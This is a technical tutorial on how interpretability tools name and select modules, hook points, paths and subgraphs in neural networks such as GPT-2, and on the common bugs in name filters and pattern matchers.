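The simplest way to select a value in a graph is to give its name. Most tools base these names on the module tree but spell them slightly differently and add their own suffixes, so a name that works in one library may match nothing in another.

### Where dotted names come from

When a developer assigns one PyTorch module to an attribute of another, as in `self.attn = ...`, PyTorch registers the inner module under that attribute's name. It names modules in a list by their positions, so the 5 in `transformer.h.5.attn` is a position in the list of blocks `h`.

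A weight's name also includes the attribute that holds the tensor. For example, the weight matrix of `c_attn` in layer 5 is named `transformer.h.5.attn.c_attn.weight`. The method `named_parameters()` lists all the weights. According to PyTorch's *Module*, `named_buffers()` separately lists tensors that a model stores but doesn't train, such as running averages.

In PyTorch, a name such as `transformer.h.5.attn` refers to a module, and the module's output has no name of its own. Interpretability libraries therefore add a suffix to the module's name, such as `.output` in nnsight or `.hook_out` in the newer class of TransformerLens.

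The compiler names operations and numbers repeated ones in order, so the first multiplication in a module is `mul` and the fourth is `mul_3`. If a later version of the code adds a multiplication before the fourth, `mul_3` still exists but refers to a different operation.

Two names can also refer to the same object, in which case PyTorch lists only the first by default. In one of PyTorch's examples, the network `nn.Sequential(l, l)` applies the same layer twice, and `named_modules()` lists the layer as `0` and omits `1`. GPT-2's embedding and unembedding likewise share one matrix. Searching `named_parameters()` for "lm_head", the name of the unembedding module, finds nothing because the matrix is listed only as `transformer.wte.weight`. Looking up `lm_head.weight` directly works, as does searching with `remove_duplicate=False`.

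### Forms of a name query

An exact string selects one module or none. In PyTorch, `model.get_submodule("transformer.h.5")` follows the path one part at a time, which is faster than searching the full list of modules.

The expression `model.transformer.h[5]` selects the same module by attribute access. The brackets are necessary because Python doesn't allow a number after a dot. For example, Bhaskhar's *Intermediate Activations* (2020) uses `model.layer3[0].downsample[1]` to select the normalization layer with the dotted name `layer3.0.downsample.1` in the image classifier ResNet-18. Some libraries, such as tdhook, accept the dotted form and convert the numbers themselves.

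Attribute access is convenient for exploring because a notebook can autocomplete the names. In graphpatch, typing `pg.graph.` and pressing Tab lists the nodes at the top of the graph, and pressing Enter on any node prints everything below it with shapes. Strings are easier to debug and to reuse on another copy of the model, the reason nice_hooks' *Module Paths* gives for using them.

A template is a string with a gap for the layer number. In Python, `f"blocks.{layer}.hook_out"` produces the names of all twelve block outputs as `layer` runs from 0 to 11. In the Rust library candle-mi, `HookPoint::AttnPattern(5)` stands for `blocks.5.attn.hook_pattern`, so a misspelled template stops the program from compiling.

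Other queries test every name in a list. According to TransformerLens' *transformer_lens.HookedRootModule module*, a name filter can be a string, a list of strings or a function that returns true or false for each name. This one keeps the residual stream after every block, under the names that the older class `HookedTransformer` uses:

```
names_filter=lambda name: name.endswith("hook_resid_post")
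```

The new class ends these names in `hook_out`, but the same suffix test would not work because other names, such as `blocks.5.attn.q.hook_out` and `blocks.5.mlp.hook_out`, also end that way.

Hugging Face's own names have a similar problem. In GPT-2, the last layer of both the attention block and the MLP is named `c_proj`. A search for names ending in `c_proj.weight` therefore returns 24 matrices, while a search for `attn.c_proj.weight` returns only the 12 that belong to attention.

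A query can use wildcards to select modules by their level in the tree. In nice_hooks, `transformer.h.5.*` selects the four modules directly inside block 5 (two layer norms, the attention block and the MLP), and `transformer.h.5.**` also selects everything inside those four.

Regular expressions are patterns that can describe almost any set of names. For example, `blocks\.\d+\.hook_out` matches the output of every block and nothing inside the blocks. In this pattern, `\d+` stands for one or more digits and `\.` for a literal dot. The pattern has to match the whole name, which Python's `re.fullmatch` ensures.

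### One request in three libraries

Suppose a researcher wants the residual stream after block 5 of GPT-2 small, for the prompt "The Eiffel Tower is in the city of". In plain PyTorch, the researcher writes a function that saves the block's output, attaches it as a hook, runs the model and removes the hook:

```
saved = {}
def save(module, args, output):
    saved["block 5"] = output.detach()

handle = model.transformer.h[5].register_forward_hook(save)
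model(tokens)
handle.remove()
```

TransformerLens needs only the name of a hook point:

```
tokens = bridge.to_tokens(prompt, prepend_bos=False)
logits, cache = bridge.run_with_cache(tokens, names_filter="blocks.5.hook_out")
resid = cache["blocks.5.hook_out"]
```

In nnsight, the request looks like ordinary attribute access:

```
with model.trace(prompt):
    resid = model.transformer.h[5].output.save()
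```

All three return a tensor of shape 1 × 10 × 768 (one prompt, ten tokens and the model's width). Block 6 receives what block 5 returns, so the TransformerLens name `blocks.6.hook_in` would give the same numbers.

Setting `prepend_bos=False` stops TransformerLens from putting a beginning-of-text token in front of the prompt, which it does by default and GPT-2's own tokenizer does not. With that token, the result would have eleven positions instead of ten, and the values at the original ten would also change because later tokens can attend to the extra one. Even with the same tokens, differences of around 0.001 can remain, because TransformerLens computes attention step by step and Hugging Face normally uses a fused version.

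In older versions of Transformers, the PyTorch GPT-2 block returned a tuple whose first element was the output tensor, so many scripts read `output[0]`. The block now returns the tensor itself, so `output[0]` selects the first prompt in the batch. These scripts still run, but the result has one fewer dimension and leaves out the other prompts.

Scripts written for `HookedTransformer` use the name `blocks.5.hook_resid_post`. Calling `bridge.enable_compatibility_mode()` makes the old names work on the new class. By default, this also changes the weights, for example by centring those that write to the residual stream so that each vector they add has a mean of zero. The predictions stay the same because layer norm subtracts the mean, but the saved residual stream contains different numbers. Passing `no_processing=True` enables the old names without changing the weights.

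### Node paths in graphpatch

graphpatch calls its names node paths. One of its examples is a path in Llama:

```
model.layers_8.mlp.down_proj.linear
```

The path goes through the ninth layer and its MLP to the module `down_proj`, and ends at `linear`, the operation inside that module. The layer is `layers_8` here and `layers.8` in PyTorch, so names copied from `named_modules()` need an underscore in place of the dot before the layer number.

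Some nodes hold several tensors in a tuple, list or dictionary. To select one of them, the researcher writes the node's path, a vertical bar and the tensor's position within the value. The small model from the previous section uses one linear layer twice and returns both results, so its output node holds a tuple of two tensors. The path `output|sub_0` selects the first tensor and `output|sub_1` the second. If the first element were a tuple, `output|sub_0.sub_1` would select its second element. For a dictionary, the key replaces `sub_0`.

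A path used for patching must identify a single tensor, so `output` alone is not valid. For the residual stream after block 5 of GPT-2, the path would be `transformer.h_5.output` if the block returns a tensor and `transformer.h_5.output|sub_0` if it returns a tuple.

### The "blocks.1" error

The most common mistake in a name filter comes from treating a layer number as plain text. Suppose `names` holds the hook names of a 12-layer model, and a researcher wants the residual stream after layer 1:

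```
[n for n in names if "blocks.1" in n and n.endswith("hook_resid_post")]
# blocks.1.hook_resid_post
# blocks.10.hook_resid_post
# blocks.11.hook_resid_post
```

The text "blocks.1" is also the beginning of "blocks.10" and "blocks.11", so the filter returns three layers. If the researcher uses the same test to switch off the attention heads of layer 1, the experiment removes 36 heads instead of 12, a quarter of all the heads in GPT-2 small. Including the dot after the number fixes the problem:

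```
[n for n in names if n.startswith("blocks.1.") and n.endswith("hook_resid_post")]
# blocks.1.hook_resid_post
```

The example in TransformerLens' *TransformerBridge Model Structure* avoids the error in the same way, with a dot after the layer number. It lists the first block's attention values with `k.startswith("blocks.0.attn")`.

In a 12-layer model, only the filter for layer 1 matches extra layers ("blocks.1" also matches layers 10 and 11), so a faulty filter can pass every test on layer 5. In an 80-layer model, "blocks.5" matches layer 5 and layers 50 to 59.

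In a regular expression, the correct pattern is `blocks\.1\.`, with a backslash before each dot. An unescaped dot matches any character, so `blocks.1.` also matches "blocks.10" and "blocks.11" and returns the same three layers as before.

Some libraries avoid the problem by comparing whole parts of a name. Kauldron's *kd.optim.select* describes a function that chooses weights for an optimizer in JAX. A plain pattern `xx` selects everything stored under the name `xx`, anywhere in the tree, but nothing stored under `xxyy`. The pattern `block_1` would therefore leave out `block_10`.

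Counting the matches before running an experiment reveals most of these errors. In TransformerLens' compatibility mode, the count can be too high because one hook point may have both an old and a new name. If a filter function matches both, `run_with_cache` stores the value under each name, but `run_with_hooks` attaches an intervention only once.

### Names that do not exist

A misspelled name can stop the program or go unnoticed, depending on the tool and sometimes on the function. The entries for TransformerLens describe the current class, `TransformerBridge`.

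| Query | Result if the name does not exist |
|---|---|
| PyTorch, `get_submodule` or `get_parameter` | `AttributeError` |
| graphpatch, `patch` | an exception at once |
| TransformerLens, `add_hook` with a string | `AttributeError` |
| TransformerLens, `get_hook_point` | `None` |
| TransformerLens, `run_with_cache` with a string | the model runs and the cache is empty |
| TransformerLens, `run_with_hooks` or `hooks` with a string | the model runs without the hook |
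| any filter function | an empty selection |

Researchers usually notice an empty cache soon, when they try to read the value. A wrong name in `run_with_hooks` is more dangerous. Suppose someone who counts layers from one tries to switch off a head at `blocks.12.attn.hook_z` in GPT-2 small, whose last layer is number 11. The model runs normally and its output doesn't change, which looks like evidence that the head is unimportant.

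A one-line check before the run prevents this:

```
assert name in bridge.hook_dict, name
```

For a filter function, the equivalent check is to collect the matching names and compare their number with the expected one.

In nnsight a name is a Python attribute, so reading an out-of-range index such as `h[12]` or a misspelled module should raise a normal Python error. Assignment is less safe because Python normally creates an attribute that doesn't exist yet, so `model.transformer.h[5].ouput = new_value` may run without changing the model.

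candle-mi accepts unknown strings on purpose, so that developers can add hook points of their own. A misspelled string therefore becomes a custom hook point instead of causing an error.

### Finding layer names in an unfamiliar model

Developers name the same parts differently from one model to the next, but nearly all transformers contain a numbered list of similar blocks. A short program can find the blocks by looking for such a list, without knowing their names.

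The program goes through the names in `named_modules()` and replaces the first number that forms a part of its own with a placeholder. In GPT-2, `transformer.h.0.attn` and `transformer.h.1.attn` both become `transformer.h.{num}.attn`. The program then counts how many names produced each template $t$ and gives the template a score:

$$\text{score}(t) = \text{count}(t) + \frac{1}{\text{length}(t)}$$

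The count matters most, and ties go to the shorter template. In GPT-2 small, every template for a part of a block has a count of 12. The template for the block itself, `transformer.h.{num}`, is 19 characters long and scores 12.053. The template for its attention module is 24 characters long and scores 12.042, so the program chooses the block. To find the attention modules, the program considers only templates that contain "attn" or "attention". Finally, it fills in the chosen template with 0, 1, 2 and so on until it reaches a name that doesn't exist.

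This works for GPT-2, Llama and many other language models, but it assumes, among other things, that no digit comes before the layer number. ResNet-18 has names such as `layer1.0.conv1`, which violate this assumption, so the program finds no template.

A program that finds attention layers by counting up from zero and stopping at the first layer without attention fails on hybrid models, which have attention in only some of their layers. If those are layers 3, 7 and 11, the program finds none in layer 0 and returns an empty list. If they are layers 0, 4 and 8, it stops at layer 1 and returns only layer 0. Collecting the layer numbers from the names that exist avoids both errors.

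Some models have more than one list of blocks. T5 has one in its encoder and one in its decoder. The two names are equally long, so in versions where both lists have the same number of blocks, their templates tie and the program returns whichever comes first. If a model also processes images and has more layers for images than for text, the program returns the image layers.

The search for "attention" fails less obviously on T5, because it returns a valid name for the wrong part of the model. The search is case-sensitive, so it misses the attention modules, which Hugging Face's code calls `SelfAttention`. It matches only the modules called `relative_attention_bias`, which are small tables of position information in the first block of the encoder and the first block of the decoder.

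The program also miscounts layers in models that reuse a block. The base version of ALBERT, another language model, runs a single block twelve times, but its module tree contains that block only once, so the program counts one layer. Comparing this count with the number of layers in the model's configuration catches this error and most of the others. It doesn't catch the tie in T5, because the encoder and decoder have the same number of blocks.

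## Selecting by type, property and path

A search by name works only if the researcher knows at least part of the name. Other queries select a node by its class, by a property such as its size, or by the path that leads to it.

Searching by class takes one line in PyTorch, because `modules()` goes through every module in a model:

```
[m for m in model.modules() if isinstance(m, torch.nn.LayerNorm)]
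```

In GPT-2 small this returns 25 modules, two for each of the twelve blocks and one after the last block. The same line with `torch.nn.Linear` returns only the unembedding, because Hugging Face's GPT-2 builds its other 48 linear layers from `Conv1D`, which does the same arithmetic but isn't a subclass of `Linear`. The researcher no longer needs module names but still has to know which classes the developer used.

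A property can be even less specific. Although the only weights of shape 768 × 768 in GPT-2 small are the twelve attention output matrices, a search for vectors of length 768 returns 74, a mixture of layer norm scales and biases and the biases of both kinds of `c_proj`.

### Refining a selection in Penzai

Penzai is a JAX library for inspecting and modifying neural networks. It treats a model as a PyTree, JAX's term for data nested in containers such as lists and dictionaries. Penzai's *Selectors and Selections* (2024) explains its queries with a small object instead of a model:

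```
obj = {"a": 1,
       "b": jnp.arange(10),                # array of 10 numbers
       "c": [{"value": jnp.arange(12)},    # array of 12 numbers
             {"value": jnp.zeros(7)},      # array of 7 zeros
             {"value": 3}]}
```

Every query starts at the root. `pz.select(obj)` is a selection with one node, the whole object, and each further method searches only inside what the previous one selected:

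```
pz.select(obj).at(lambda root: root["c"]).at_instances_of(jax.Array)
```

Here `.at` narrows the selection to the list `c`, and `.at_instances_of` finds the two arrays in it. Without `.at`, the query would also return `b`.

| Query by | Method | Result on `obj` |
|---|---|---|
| function | `.at(lambda root: root["c"][1]["value"])` | the seven zeros |
| type | `.at_instances_of(int)` | the numbers 1 and 3 |
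| condition | `.at_subtrees_where(...)`, asking for arrays of at most ten entries | the arrays of ten and seven entries |
| key path | `.at_keypaths(...)` | the nodes at the listed paths |
| structure | `.at_pytree_leaves()` | all five values |

A key path, JAX's counterpart of a dotted name, is a sequence of dictionary keys, list positions and attribute names. The function given to `.at` can use only the structure of the object, because Penzai calls it on a stand-in with the same structure. `.at_subtrees_where` can select nodes by their values.

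`.where` narrows a selection to the nodes that meet a further condition, and `.pick_nth_selected(2)` keeps only the third node. `.refine` runs a separate query inside each selected node, which helps when different classes need different treatment. One of Penzai's examples uses it to take field `a` from every object of class `Foo` and field `b` from every object of class `Bar`. In a model, the same method could collect the output matrix of every attention layer and the second matrix of every MLP.

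`.invert` selects what the query left out, in the largest pieces possible. Suppose a query on `obj` selects the first dictionary in `c` and the number 3. That leaves eight of the object's ten nodes, counting containers, but the inverse has only three: `a`, `b` and the whole second dictionary in `c`. The root, the list and the third dictionary are excluded because they contain something selected, and the array in the first dictionary is excluded because it is part of a selected node. The seven zeros are not selected separately because they are already in the second dictionary.

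Before using a selection, the researcher can check its size. `.count()` returns the number of nodes, and `.assert_count_is(2)` stops the program if there aren't exactly two. The assertion can go in the middle of a chain, so the check and the edit fit in one expression. `.get()` also acts as a check, since it raises an error unless the selection holds exactly one node. `.get_sequence()` returns the selected values in order, and `.get_by_path()` returns them with their key paths.

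`.set` replaces every selected node with a given value, and `.apply` replaces each one with the result of a function. `.set_by_path` accepts the output of `.get_by_path`, so a program can take out some of the weights, change them and put them back. Penzai's tutorial uses this pair to compute gradients only for arrays with more than one entry.

JAX arrays are immutable, so these Penzai methods return a modified copy and leave the original object unchanged. Someone who writes `pz.select(model)....set(0)` without storing the result is still using the old model.

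A model's PyTree contains its layers and weights, but activations exist only during a run. To capture an activation, a researcher can select a layer and use `.insert_after` to add another layer after it that stores the values passing through. Penzai raises an error if the selected layer is not an item in a list or tuple.

### Matches inside other matches

The example object contains four dictionaries, the outer one and the three in the list. The query `pz.select(obj).at_instances_of(dict)` returns one.

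This happens because no selected node may contain another, according to Penzai's *Selection*, the reference page for these methods. When matches are nested, Penzai returns the outermost, which here is the entire object. With `innermost=True`, it returns the three inner dictionaries. No setting returns all four. The restriction makes edits unambiguous, because replacing an outer node would otherwise discard an inner one that the program still had to change.

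Counting doesn't always reveal the problem. Consider a list with three dictionaries:

```
layers = [{"name": "first"},
          {"name": "second", "inner": {"name": "third"}}]
```

A search for the outermost dictionaries returns the first and second, and a search for the innermost returns the first and third. Both searches return two dictionaries, so `.assert_count_is(2)` passes for either. Printing the key paths shows which selection the researcher has.

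Nested matches are common in real models because a container such as PyTorch's `Sequential` often holds others of the same class. PyTorch's `modules()` lists all of them, so the same type query can give different counts in PyTorch and Penzai.

To change every match, including nested ones, Penzai's reference suggests a loop that selects the outermost matches, changes them and searches again until none are left. As printed, the loop calls `selection.empty()`, but the method is `is_empty()`. Each search begins with the selected node itself, so the loop ends only if the change stops a node from matching. It would finish when replacing every dictionary with a list, but when adding an entry to every dictionary, it would keep selecting the outer one and never finish. The page also gives a recursive function based on `.at_children()` that visits every node once, which is safer.

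### Selectors borrowed from web pages

CSS, the language that sets the appearance of web pages, has a compact notation for choosing elements by type, name and position in a tree. The Python library k1lib applies this notation to PyTorch modules. A plain word matches a module's class, and a word after `#` matches its name. A space means "anywhere inside", `>` means "directly inside" and `*` means every module.

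The documentation's example network has a container named `bulk` with four modules: a linear layer `0`, an activation `1`, a block `2` of class `SkipBlock` and a linear layer `3`. The block contains `seq`, which alternates three linear layers with three `LeakyReLU` activations, and `gate`, which holds a linear layer `lin` and a `sigmoid`.

| Selector | Modules selected |
|---|---|
| `SkipBlock LeakyReLU` | the three activations in `seq` |
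| `#gate > #lin` | the linear layer in the gate |
| `#bulk > #0` | the first layer of the network |
| `SkipBlock #0` | the first layer of `seq` |
| `SkipBlock *` | all ten modules inside the block |

Two modules in this network are named `0`, and the selectors in the third and fourth rows distinguish them by their surrounding modules. GPT-2 similarly has several modules named `c_proj`, and `GPT2Attention > #c_proj` would select the twelve in attention without specifying the path above them.

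The last row includes both `seq` and the six modules in it. Penzai would not allow that selection, but k1lib only attaches labels to modules, and a module and its parts can both have labels. The user writes the labels after a colon, as in `SkipBlock > #seq: propA`, and can later request all modules with the label `propA`. In the documentation's example, this returns two modules, although only `seq` was given that label. The other is the layer selected by `#bulk > #0`, which k1lib treats as having every label because its selector was written without one.

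### Selecting settings before the model exists

Fiddle is a library for configuring Python programs, including neural networks. A Fiddle configuration is a graph of objects that record which classes to build and with which settings. Fiddle's *Select API* gives this example of a query by class:

```
select(my_config, MyDenseAttention).set(num_heads=12, head_dim=512)
```

The line changes both settings for every attention layer of that class. It also affects subclasses, unless the user passes `match_subclasses=False`.

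A query can instead select by tag, a label that developers attach to individual settings. `select(my_config, tag=DType).set(value=jnp.float32)` changes the number format to float32 in every setting tagged `DType`, whatever the setting's name or the class it belongs to. The query misses any setting that developers forgot to tag. An empty selection currently raises no error by default, though the library's developers plan to change that. Passing `check_nonempty=True` turns the error on.

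A Penzai selection stores the nodes it found, while a Fiddle selection stores the query and searches again on each use. If a script uses a Fiddle selection to replace every `MyDenseAttention` with a different class and then reuses the selection, it is empty. The documentation advises against relying on selections after such changes. Fiddle also can't reach weights or activations, which don't exist until the program builds and runs the model.

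### Models whose layers differ

In GPT-2 every block has the same parts, so a script can inspect `blocks[0]` and treat the other eleven the same way. This doesn't work in hybrid models, where only some layers have attention. The others may use an alternative such as a state-space model (SSM), which carries a running summary of the text forward instead of looking back at earlier tokens.

TransformerLens can find the blocks that contain a given part. In a twelve-layer hybrid model with attention in layers 3, 7 and 11, `bridge.blocks_with("attn")` returns those three blocks with their layer numbers. According to TransformerLens' *transformer_lens.model_bridge.bridge module*, the method checks only registered submodules, because a Hugging Face block may have an unrelated internal attribute of the same name. `block_submodules(3)` lists the parts of block 3, and `layer_types()` gives each block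 a label such as "attn+mlp" or "ssm+mlp".

Layer numbers matter most when a program stacks weights into one tensor. For the hybrid above, `stack_params_for` returns the list `[3, 7, 11]` and a tensor with three entries along its first dimension. Entry 1 holds the weights of layer 7. A script written for GPT-2, where each entry's position equals its layer number, would report them as layer 1. On hybrid models, positions in TransformerLens' matrices for comparing attention heads also differ from layer numbers, and `composition_layer_indices()` returns the list needed to convert between them.

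### One value with two readers

Queries for nodes can't express every question about a network. Suppose node A feeds both B and C, and both feed D. A researcher who wants to know how A affects D through B alone needs to select A only as an input to B.

Numbers make the difference visible. Let B have a second input, E, as components of real networks usually do, and let

$$b = 10a + e, \qquad c = 3a, \qquad d = b + c$$

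On one prompt, a is 1 and e is 0, so d is 13. On another, a is 2 and e is 5, so d is 31. The researcher runs the first prompt and replaces some of its values with those from the second.

| Replaced in the first run | b | c | d |
|---|---|---|---|
| nothing | 10 | 3 | 13 |
| A | 20 | 6 | 26 |
| B | 25 | 3 | 28 |
| A as read by B | 20 | 3 | 23 |
| A as read by C | 10 | 6 | 16 |

Replacing a set of nodes can never give 23. That result needs b to be 20, which requires a to be 2, and c to be 3, which requires a to be 1, but a node has only one value in a run. Replacing B directly doesn't help, because B's value from the second prompt also includes the change in E.

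To isolate the path from A to B, a researcher can replace A and hold C at its original value, as Wang and colleagues do in path patching to isolate the route from one head to another. This requires freezing everything that A feeds except B. In GPT-2 small, L5H3 feeds the query, key and value inputs of 72 later heads, seven MLPs and the output, for a total of 224 edges.

Selecting the edge itself is simpler. AutoCircuit, a library for circuit discovery, names edges with strings such as `MLP 2->A2.4.Q`, where `A2.4.Q` is the query input of head 4 in layer 2. In this notation, the edge from L5H3 to the query input of head 9 in layer 9 would be `A5.3->A9.9.Q`. *How To Do Patching Fast* explains that selecting all the edges out of a node has the same effect as selecting the node. In the small example, replacing A for both B and C gives 26 again.

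However, an edge covers only one step. If B also fed another node, F, replacing the value B reads from A would also change what F receives. To study only the route from A through B to D, the researcher needs a query for the whole path.

Papers use "path patching" for several of these selections. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a survey, defines it as replacing the value on a single edge. Wang and colleagues' version also lets the change travel through MLPs. Between a head in layer 2 and a head in layer 5, a route can pass through or skip each of three MLPs, so their version covers eight routes instead of only the direct one. Anyone comparing results needs to check which version each paper used.

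### Giving each reader its own copy

*Localizing Model Behavior with Path Patching* (Goldowsky-Dill, MacLeod and colleagues, 2023) turns path queries into node queries by copying nodes. If A feeds B and C, the method makes a separate copy of A for each. The copy that feeds B is then its own node, so an ordinary selection can include it.

They call the operation Treeify and demonstrate it on a network with two layers, $f_0$ and $f_1$, each of which adds its output to its input:

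$$y = f_1(f_0(x) + x) + f_0(x) + x$$

The input appears four times because there are four paths from the input to the output: through both layers, through either one, or through neither. To replace the input $x$ with another input $x'$ on the path through both layers, one changes only the first $x$:

$$y = f_1(f_0(x') + x) + f_0(x) + x$$

The layer $f_0$ now has two different outputs in the same calculation, which no selection of nodes in the original graph could arrange.

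The number of copies doubles with each layer that has such a bypass. GPT-2 small has 24 of these layers, counting attention and MLP separately, and so about 16.8 million paths, even without splitting the attention layers into heads. Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues reduce the computation by using the same $x'$ on every path they replace, so if several paths need $f_0(x')$, the program computes it once and reuses it. *Observable Propagation* (2023) describes an implementation that calculates the altered values along a chosen path without copying the whole graph.

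The paths a query can select also depend on how finely the graph divides each value. A researcher can rewrite an activation as the sum of two nodes, its projection onto some direction and the remainder, without changing what the network computes. The two parts can then belong to different paths.

Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues used such queries to test a well-known account of induction heads, in a model with two layers of eight heads and no MLPs. According to the account, head 0.0 passes on the identity of the previous token. The induction heads 1.5 and 1.6 use that information in their keys, while their queries and values take the current token directly from the embedding. The hypothesis therefore includes the paths from head 0.0 to the induction heads' keys but excludes those to their queries and values, a distinction that a list of important heads couldn't express.

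The team replaced the activations on every excluded path into the induction heads with activations from another text, then measured how closely the model's loss on each token matched the original. On their scale, 100% means no change in loss and 0% means that the hypothesis does no better than one in which the two heads don't matter. The simple hypothesis scored 28.2%. One reason for the low score was that the values of the induction heads also used information about the current token that had passed through heads in layer 0. Adding those eight paths to the hypothesis raised the score for the values alone from 64.1% to 86.2%. With similar additions for queries and keys, and others for longer contexts and repeated words, the full hypothesis reached 73.5%.

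A high score means the selected paths are sufficient, but other selections might score equally well. Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues give the example of a behaviour decided by a majority vote among identical components. Any selection that contains a majority of them gets a perfect score, although the components outside it have the same function.

### What a path search has to remember

A program that searches for nodes can test each one just once, but doing the same in a search for paths can give wrong answers. Suppose A reaches D through both B and C, and a query should select A only if it reaches D through B. The program works backwards from D and, like most graph searches, keeps a list of visited nodes so that it doesn't examine any twice. If it tries C first, it reaches A by the wrong route, rejects it and marks it as visited. When it later tries B, it skips A and finds nothing. It would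 have found A if it had tried B first, so the result depends on the order in which the program stores D's inputs.

To avoid this, the program has to remember each node together with how much of the required route it has already followed:

```
(D, B not passed) -> (C, B not passed) -> (A, B not passed)   no match
(D, B not passed) -> (B, B passed)     -> (A, B passed)       match
```

A now has two entries, and rejecting one doesn't affect the other. A query with one required stop has at most two entries per node, so a search of GPT-2 small's 158-node graph for everything that reaches the output through L5H3 examines at most 316 entries. The huge number of paths matters only if the researcher wants to list every complete route.

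The program has to return the route along with the node. If it returns only "A", the next step will change A for both B and C. With the route D, B, A, that step only has to copy those three nodes, so that the new D reads the new B, the new B reads the new A, and C still reads the old A.

Redwood Research, which developed causal scrubbing, built its library rust_circuit around matchers that follow paths. The code is in a public repository, `rust_circuit_public`.

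## Matching patterns and asking logical questions

A path is a chain of nodes, but some patterns have branches, such as a softmax applied to the product of two values. Compilers have tools for finding such patterns. Database theorists and verification researchers have developed languages for asking questions about the network as a whole, such as whether any input in some range can activate a neuron.

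### How a matcher finds a subgraph

Compilers search for patterns in order to replace them with faster code. The user supplies a small graph, and the matcher looks for every place in the model's graph where the same operations are connected in the same way. In `torch.fx`, the pattern can be an ordinary Python function:

```
def pattern(a, b):
    m = torch.matmul(a, b)
    return torch.softmax(m, dim=-1)
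```

Suppose the model is one attention head, without scaling or masking:

```
q = torch.matmul(x, wq)
k = torch.matmul(x, wk)
v = torch.matmul(x, wv)
s = torch.matmul(q, k.transpose(0, 1))
p = torch.softmax(s, dim=-1)
out = torch.matmul(p, v)
```

A search for matrix multiplications returns five nodes here, but the pattern has only one match, in which `m` corresponds to `s` and the softmax to `p`. Variable names don't matter because matching depends on which operation uses which result, as PyTorch's *torch.fx.subgraph_rewriter.replace_pattern* explains.

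The source code in Debian's *matcher_utils.py*, a copy from PyTorch 2.6, shows the steps:

1. Find the pattern's anchors, the nodes whose results nothing else in the pattern uses. Here the only anchor is the softmax.
2. List the nodes in the model that perform the same operation as the anchor. Here that is `p`.
3. Walk backwards from each candidate through both graphs at once, comparing operations and arguments. Both softmaxes have `dim=-1`, and both take their input from a `torch.matmul`.
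4. Stop at the pattern's inputs, which match anything. Here `a` matches `q` and `b` matches the transposed `k`.
5. If the pattern has several anchors, find a match for each, and make sure that any value they share in the pattern corresponds to a single node in the model.

The walk goes backwards because a value can have many users but only one producer, so there is never a choice of route. Trying combinations of anchors could take exponential time in theory, though according to a comment in the code, this is unlikely in practice.

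A researcher usually wants only one node from the match. PyTorch's experimental class `SubgraphMatcherWithNameNodeMap` lets the user label nodes in the pattern. If the pattern also returns the dictionary `{"scores": m}`, then `match.name_node_map["scores"]` is the node in the model that matches `m`. The researcher can thus select the attention scores by the nodes around them, without knowing their name.

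### Matches that the matcher discards

The matcher discards some correct matches because a compiler couldn't safely replace them. If the model above also returned `s`, the matcher would discard the match, since replacing the two operations with one would remove `s`. Adding `m` to the pattern's return values restores the match. When matches overlap, the matcher keeps only the first unless the user sets `remove_overlapping_matches=False`.

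These rules can make a search miss a large part of a transformer. The residual stream of GPT-2 small is a chain of 24 additions, two for each layer, but a search for one addition that feeds another returns none of the 23 neighbouring pairs. Each sum reaches the next addition directly and also through a layer norm followed by attention or an MLP. If a compiler merged the two additions into one operation, that operation would need its own result as an input. The matcher therefore rejects the pair even if the pattern returns both sums. A path search doesn't have this restriction, so it suits this case better.

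### How equivalent code defeats a pattern

The matcher compares how calculations are written, so code that gives the same numbers as the pattern can fail to match it. In the examples below, `kt` stands for the transposed keys, and `torch.fx` has traced both the pattern and the model.

| Code in the model | Why the pattern misses it |
|---|---|
| `torch.softmax(q @ kt, dim=-1)` | the graph records `@` as a different function from `torch.matmul` |
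| `torch.matmul(q, kt).softmax(dim=-1)` | the softmax is a method call, not a function call |
| `torch.softmax(torch.matmul(q, kt), -1)` | the code passes -1 by position, not by name |
| `e = torch.exp(torch.matmul(q, kt))`, then `e / e.sum(-1, keepdim=True)` | the graph contains no softmax |

Converting both the pattern and the model with `torch.export` translates the different ways of writing the computation into one set of basic operations. This fixes the first three cases but doesn't turn the fourth into a softmax.

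The pattern also finds none of GPT-2's twelve attention layers, because GPT-2 rescales and masks the scores between the multiplication and the softmax. A longer pattern could include those steps, but developers can order them differently. Dividing the scores by 8 gives the same result as dividing the queries by 8 before the multiplication:

$$\frac{QK^\top}{8} = \frac{Q}{8}\,K^\top$$

Tools for ONNX, a file format that stores a network as a graph of operations, have the same problem and some partial remedies. Microsoft's *A Simple Example* searches for GELU, a smooth relative of ReLU, with a pattern for this formula:

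$$0.5\cdot\Big(x\cdot\big(\mathrm{erf}(x/\sqrt{2})+1\big)\Big)$$

Here erf is the error function, which ONNX provides as a single operation. The pattern contains two multiplications and one addition, and a developer could write each with its inputs in either order, which makes eight versions. Microsoft's *Rewriter Tutorial* lists the library's `commute` parameter for swapped inputs and "OR patterns" for alternatives. Swapping inputs doesn't cover regrouping, as in `(0.5 * x) * (...)`, so that version needs its own alternative. GPT-2 approximates GELU with tanh instead of erf, so none of the eight versions would find its activations.

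No list of alternatives can be complete, because infinitely many networks compute any given function. Testing whether two networks compute the same function is also hard in general. Grohe (2026) reports in *Query Languages for Machine-Learning Models* that it is NP-complete to decide whether a ReLU network with one input and one output ever gives a nonzero result. No fast method can always solve this problem unless P = NP.

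### Selecting nodes and testing statements

A pattern search returns places in a graph, while other questions have a yes-or-no answer. In logic, the first kind of question corresponds to an open formula, which is a condition with a blank to fill in. For example, "removing neuron z changes the output by less than 0.1" has the blank z, and a program can collect every neuron that meets the condition. A closed formula, such as "there is a neuron whose removal changes the output by less than 0.1", has no blank, so it is either true or false.

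Putting "there is a z such that" or "for every z" in front of an open formula closes it. "For every" statements need care when a selection may be empty. If a misspelled name selects nothing, "every selected neuron has a positive bias" is true because no selected neuron contradicts it.

### A black-box and a white-box language

*Query languages for neural networks* (Grohe, Standke and colleagues, 2024) compares two languages for asking both kinds of question. It covers feedforward networks in which each hidden neuron computes a weighted sum of its inputs, adds a bias and applies ReLU, and the output neuron does the same without the ReLU.

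The black-box language, FO(**R**, F), is first-order logic over the real numbers. Its formulas combine arithmetic and comparisons with "and", "or", "not", "for every" and "there is". The symbol F stands for the function that the network computes. Variables stand for numbers, so a formula can't mention a neuron or a weight. This closed formula states that the network is robust around an input $a$:

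$$\forall x\,\big(d(x,a) < \varepsilon \;\rightarrow\; |F(x)-F(a)| < \delta\big)$$

If an input is less than $\varepsilon$ away from $a$, its output is less than $\delta$ away from $F(a)$.

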